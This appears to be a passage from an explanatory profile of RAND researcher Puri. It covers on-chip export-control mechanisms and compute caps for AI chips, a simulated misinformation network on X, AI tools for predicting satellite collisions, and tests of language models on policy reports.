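Rival manufacturers are a problem in both cases. Rohlf argues that unless every GPU covered by the export controls has the feature, there is "no protection at all", because an adversary will take the easiest route to computing power. That goes too far, since pushing a buyer towards alternatives still has some effect if they are slower, scarcer or more expensive. Ordinary export controls rely on the same logic. But the effect shrinks as Chinese chips improve, and a control that customers dislike gives them another reason to switch.

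The existing export controls carry a similar risk. CNAS warns that controls broad enough to work could lead foreign buyers to remove American technology from their supply chains. Some of those buyers might still choose an American chip with a built-in limit, depending on whether they prefer a chip that a regulator can stop to a Chinese one that may be slower.

### What honest owners would risk

An honest customer would be buying a chip that someone else can shut down. A criminal or foreign government that gained control of the licensing system might shut down data centres across a country. Reporting features add another risk, because any channel that carries information to a regulator could leak a company's secrets. O'Gara and colleagues suggest sending as little data as possible, with the owner's knowledge, or enforcing the rules on the chip so that it needn't report anything. Offline licensing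 reveals fairly little, because the regulator needs to know only which chips the licences are for.

The closest precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to encrypt voice calls while giving the government a way to listen in. Officials said it would help to stop terrorists. After objections about privacy and weaknesses in the technology, the chip was never widely adopted. Supporters of HEMs reply that HEMs would apply to far fewer people, because high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023.

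That addresses the fear of mass surveillance better than the fear of political pressure. A government could withhold licences to gain leverage in a trade dispute or to punish a company it disliked. Laws, courts and public reporting can restrain a government at home but do little to reassure a buyer abroad. O'Gara and colleagues propose that chips reject any change to the rules unless several countries approve it. Ansari expects importing countries to reject any system in which one state controls the chips, however good the engineering, and notes that nobody has worked out a system of shared control in detail.

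Manufacturers could gain export sales and also use the same features to enforce their own terms, for instance by stopping customers from building data centres out of cheaper gaming chips. But that benefits the seller, so it is unlikely to persuade a doubtful buyer.

### What a cap on computing achieves

Both RAND designs limit computing power on the assumption that dangerous AI systems need a lot of it. That assumption weakens as algorithms improve. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above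 that level to the government.

A cap such as the fixed set would weaken as algorithms improve. At the speeds assumed earlier, 256 chips need about three years for a training run of 10^25 operations. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by three quarters each year, then two years later those chips could get the same result in about ten weeks. BIS could reduce the number of chips in a set, but that would restrict more of the ordinary customers the exemption was meant to help.

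A cap can still hold a developer back relative to its competitors, because those with more chips benefit from better algorithms too. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But if the worry is a particular ability, such as designing a weapon, keeping a developer behind the leaders offers little protection once that ability becomes cheap. In the RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) models how the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall after someone demonstrates it, and how more people then have reason to acquire it.

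A developer needs even less computing to download and adapt a model that someone else has released, typically less than 1 per cent of what the original training took. A fixed set of 256 chips would barely hinder that. An offline licence would count the operations, but a regulator could not tell from the total whether the chip had been adapting a dangerous model or running a harmless one.

In a 2026 paper that Ansari cites, Puri found that models well below the usual computing thresholds can pose significant safety risks, and that simply adjusting the thresholds to stop them would disrupt a good deal of harmless academic and business work.

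## What else has Puri studied at RAND?

Outside his work on chips, much of Puri's research at RAND has been hands-on machine learning. His role is clearest in *Digital cloning of online social networks* (Puri, Hassler and colleagues, 2024), a study of online misinformation on which he is first and corresponding author. It describes a simulated copy of about 10,000 users of X, formerly Twitter, from a network that shared misinformation. The researchers wanted a low-cost way to test countermeasures before anyone used them at scale.

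### A copy of a misinformation network

The copy is an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individual actors follow rules and their interactions produce the overall pattern. Most earlier models of this kind treated misinformation like a disease with a fixed chance of infection, regardless of what the post was about. Puri and colleagues let that chance vary with the post, its author and the reader.

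They started from one post, a vaccine conspiracy theory from May 2021 with about 600 reshares. They found the users who had spread it, added accounts that had exchanged reshares with them over the previous three months, and kept the roughly 10,000 most active. Two users counted as linked if one had reshared the other's posts. They didn't use follower lists because those would have missed people who reshare posts from accounts they don't follow, and because X's limits on data requests made the lists impractical to collect.

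A clustering algorithm sorted the users into nine communities. The largest, which the team labelled "COVID Vaccines", had 3,317 members. Other communities posted mainly about Donald Trump and Joe Biden, Canadian politics, or the campaign to free Julian Assange.

In each run, the author shares a post, and the simulation calculates how likely each connected user is to reshare it, then uses a random draw to decide whether they do. Anyone who reshares the post exposes their own connections to it, and the process continues until nobody new reshares it. Because chance strongly affects the results, the team ran each scenario 1,000 times.

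### Estimating whether someone will reshare a post

A separate machine-learning model supplies the probabilities. It needs the text as numbers, so a small language model first converts each post into an "embedding", a list of numbers that is similar for posts on similar subjects. For each combination of post, author and reader, the prediction model then receives:

- an embedding of the post itself (96 numbers)
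- averages of what the author has written and what the reader has reshared in the past (24 numbers each)
- account statistics, such as how many followers each has and how often each reshares other people's posts

The model is a set of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. The data contained 35.3 million observations, of which 130,432, or 0.37 per cent, were reshares. The team trained the model on about a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest.

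Because reshares were so rare, a model that always predicted "no" would be right 99.6 per cent of the time without identifying a single reshare. Puri and colleagues therefore checked how well the model ranked likely reshares above unlikely ones. It did slightly worse on new data than on its training data, but its performance stayed roughly steady on posts up to July 2021, three months after the training period. They also sorted its predictions into 100 groups, compared each group's predictions with its actual reshare rate, and corrected the probabilities to match.

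For all of these estimates, the team assumed that followers saw every post, because it had no record of who saw which posts. If a user never scrolled far enough to see a post, the team counted that as a decision not to share it. The estimates could be wrong if X changed how it chooses which posts to show people.

### How closely the copy matched the original

Puri and colleagues compared the proportion of each community that reshared the original vaccine post in the simulation with the proportion that did so in reality. The average error was 7.0 percentage points, compared with 8.1 for a simpler simulation that gave everyone the same fixed probability of resharing. The detailed model reduced the error by about 14 per cent, on a single post. Both errors look large, since 600 reshares in a network of 10,000 users is only 6 per cent.

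The team also predicted the reach of about 10,000 other posts from across the network, and the predictions correlated reasonably well with the posts' actual reach. But some authors get far more reshares than others, so a model can do well on this test based only on who wrote each post. To isolate the effect of wording, the team also tested about 1,000 posts by one author. The correlation was still positive but weak, which is disappointing for a system designed to be sensitive to language. To save computing time, these tests covered only the first round of reshares, so they don't show whether the simulation predicts longer chains accurately.

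The simulated network was also too small. The vaccine post came from an account with about 100,000 followers, ten times as many people as the whole network. To compensate, the team multiplied every probability by 3. They chose 3 because it brought the total number of reshares close to the real total, so the match in totals is no evidence that the simulation works.

The multiplier can also change how a post spreads. Suppose every user has 200 connections and reshares with the average probability of 0.37 per cent:

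new reshares per share = 200 × 0.0037 = 0.74.

Each share leads to about 0.74 more, so the post dies out after about four shares in total (1 ÷ (1 − 0.74) ≈ 3.8). Multiplying by 3 raises that figure to about 2.2, and the post keeps spreading until it runs short of new people. A campaign that made everyone 20 per cent less likely to reshare would cut the total by more than a third in the first case, but in the second each share would still lead to about 1.8 more and the post would keep spreading. The simulated benefit of a countermeasure can therefore depend heavily on the multiplier, which the team chose to fit the total.

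The most novel component, which imitated the comments that people on X often add when they share a post, changed infection rates by less than 1 per cent. In the team's data, posts shared with a comment got about 50 per cent more views than plain reshares. Puri and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo write comments in the style of particular users, using examples of their past ones. Only about 1 per cent of users had written enough comments for this.

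### Testing countermeasures

In one experiment, Puri and colleagues ranked users by how many reshares they had caused in the simulation, then blocked up to 1,000 of the most influential, and the spread fell steeply. But this ranking came from simulating the same post, whereas a real moderator must choose accounts before knowing how a post will spread. A thousand accounts is also a tenth of the network, and blocked users in the simulation can't return under new names. The team warned that moderators must weigh the benefits of blocking against free expression and users' trust.

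The other experiment simulated "inoculation", or teaching people to recognise misinformation. The team made some members of the COVID Vaccines community about 20 per cent less likely to spread the post, and the total fell as the proportion of inoculated members rose. Some fall was almost inevitable, so the useful result would be its size, which depends on the multiplier and the 20 per cent figure. That figure came from a randomised trial of media literacy training in the United States and India. The trial measured how well people told mainstream news from false news, which may not predict what they share.

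Puri and colleagues also compared how posts on different topics spread in the simulation. Posts about election fraud, global warming and a flat earth spread widely, while a soup recipe and a post about genetically modified food did not. The researchers used only one post per topic, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the wording. The post about genetically modified food, for instance, claimed that such food was safe and that organic food was a scam, which is nearly the reverse of the usual conspiracy theory.

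Puri and colleagues called the system a proof of concept and suggested replacing the prediction model with language models trained on each community. Other researchers have since moved towards simulations in which language models play the users. In November 2024, Yang and colleagues described OASIS, a simulator that can run up to a million such users, who write posts and comments as well as reshare them. Simulated users who write convincingly may still behave unrealistically, so these larger simulations still need to be compared with real records, as Puri's team tried to do.

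### Predicting satellite collisions

Puri has also worked on AI for the US Space Force, which warns satellite operators about possible collisions. Tran, Puri and colleagues developed two neural network tools for this job and described them in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Space Domain Awareness*, a 72-page report RAND published in November 2024. RAND lists Puri second among the report's eight authors.

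The Space Force tracks nearly 45,000 objects in orbit, and any two of them might collide. The number of pairs is

45,000 × 44,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.01 billion.

Doubling the number of objects would roughly quadruple the number of pairs. Simple checks can rule out many of them. For example, a satellite that never rises above 600 kilometres can't hit one that never drops below 1,000. For the rest, the Space Force has to predict where both objects will be, allowing for uneven gravity, the thin upper atmosphere and solar weather. It also needs to know how uncertain each prediction is, because a predicted miss of one kilometre is reassuring only if the error is much smaller than that.

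Li Ang Zhang, the RAND team's leader, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As Space Gets More Crowded, Space Force Needs New AI Tools* that the computers that do this work are "very old and at capacity" and have been for at least ten years. A $49.7 million programme to replace them was two years behind schedule. Zhang's team designed its tools to help until the new system was ready.

The Elliptical Screening Process Tool sorts pairs of objects. Screening of this kind checks whether other objects may enter an imaginary ellipsoid around a satellite. The Orbital State Propagator Tool predicts an object's future position and speed, and how the uncertainty in both will grow. Some catalogues list the report that describes these tools under Nacouzi, Jacques and colleagues, with Puri last.

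Both tools replace slow calculations with quick approximations from a trained network. RAND says Puri has built similar "surrogate models" to forecast natural phenomena, so this project was close to his background in physics.

The team focused on Bayesian neural networks. An ordinary neural network has one fixed value for each internal connection and normally gives one answer to a given question. A Bayesian network has a range of plausible values for each connection, so running it repeatedly with different values from those ranges produces a spread of answers. A wide spread indicates high uncertainty, and an analyst can then run a full calculation for those cases. According to the report's abstract, which the bookseller Menrva Books (2024) reproduces, the Bayesian networks outperformed standard ones and offered a suitable trade-off against traditional methods.

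Zhang described that trade-off as "much, much faster, but a little less accurate". How much accuracy the Space Force can give up depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 of the billion pairs are dangerous, and that a tool catches 99.9 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. It would pass on about 10 million pairs, cutting the number of full calculations by 99 per cent, but it would miss 10 dangerous ones. Missing a dangerous pair could mean losing a satellite, while a false alarm only wastes computing time. Zhang suggested using the AI for a "first cut" while the old computers continued their calculations in the background. If those calculations eventually covered every pair, they would find the dangers the AI had missed, later than the AI would have but perhaps still in time to act.

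It is hard to prove that a tool rarely misses anything, because satellite collisions are too rare to provide much training or test data. Records of close approaches are more plentiful, but in many of them an operator moved the satellite, so nobody knows whether it would have collided. The RAND team generated its own data for both tools and tested them on fairly old machines, but couldn't try them on the Space Force's classified computers. Zhang was confident that they would run there and said the team was discussing next steps with the Space Force, but gave no details. Meanwhile, the government was moving routine space traffic tracking to the Commerce Department, which could change who would use such tools.

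The same eight people wrote a companion volume, *Characterizing the Impact on Mission Effectiveness*, about what AI tools could contribute to the Space Force's tracking work as a whole. Li Ang Zhang's RAND staff page lists Zhang as first author and Puri as fifth.

### Can language models understand policy reports?

RAND's staff page for Puri lists 13 publications. A recent one, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), is about the use of AI in RAND's own line of work. It presents a test in which a language model reads a claim about a report and judges how faithful the claim is to the report. Puri is the second of four authors.

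The test has six categories of truthfulness instead of just "true" and "false", which are meant to show how a model handles claims that are partly wrong, that the report doesn't support, or that a reader would have to infer. This matters in policy work because a summary can mislead without containing an outright falsehood. For example, if a report says a measure "may reduce" smuggling, a summary that says it "reduces" smuggling omits the uncertainty.

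The systems chose the right category between 48 and 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing among six equally common categories. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish a near miss from a serious error, such as accepting a claim that the report contradicts. Abdurahaman and colleagues concluded that these systems might need changes and further testing before anyone relied on them for high-stakes policy work.

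The result applies to basic versions of the systems, and the team recommended trying newer reasoning models and better ways of retrieving information. It also recommended testing claims that draw on several reports, which is closer to what a policy analyst does. Writing the test was hard to automate because AI systems struggled to produce complex, high-quality claims, and the researchers had to correct much of the systems' output.

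### Small models and AI governance

Puri's main known work on AI governance since the chip paper is a 2026 paper on the dangers of smaller models, whose findings Ansari cites. It is almost certainly *Small models, big threats*, which CSAuthors, an index of computer science papers, lists under January 2026. The index also lists a December 2025 paper on a research assistant that combines human and AI analysis. That would fit Puri's interests, but the index is weak evidence of authorship because it also lists a 2015 paper on testing circuit designs under his name, probably by someone else with the same name.

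A rough calculation shows why small models are awkward for rules based on computing power. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

6 × adjustable values × pieces of text,

where a piece is a word or part of one. A model with 8 billion adjustable values, trained on 15 trillion pieces of text, would need about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. That is 7 per cent of the European Union's threshold of 10^25. To cover this model, regulators would have to lower the threshold to about a fourteenth of its present level, with the side effects Puri warned about.

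Small models are also a problem for the fixed set. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, 256 chips could train this model in about 12 weeks.
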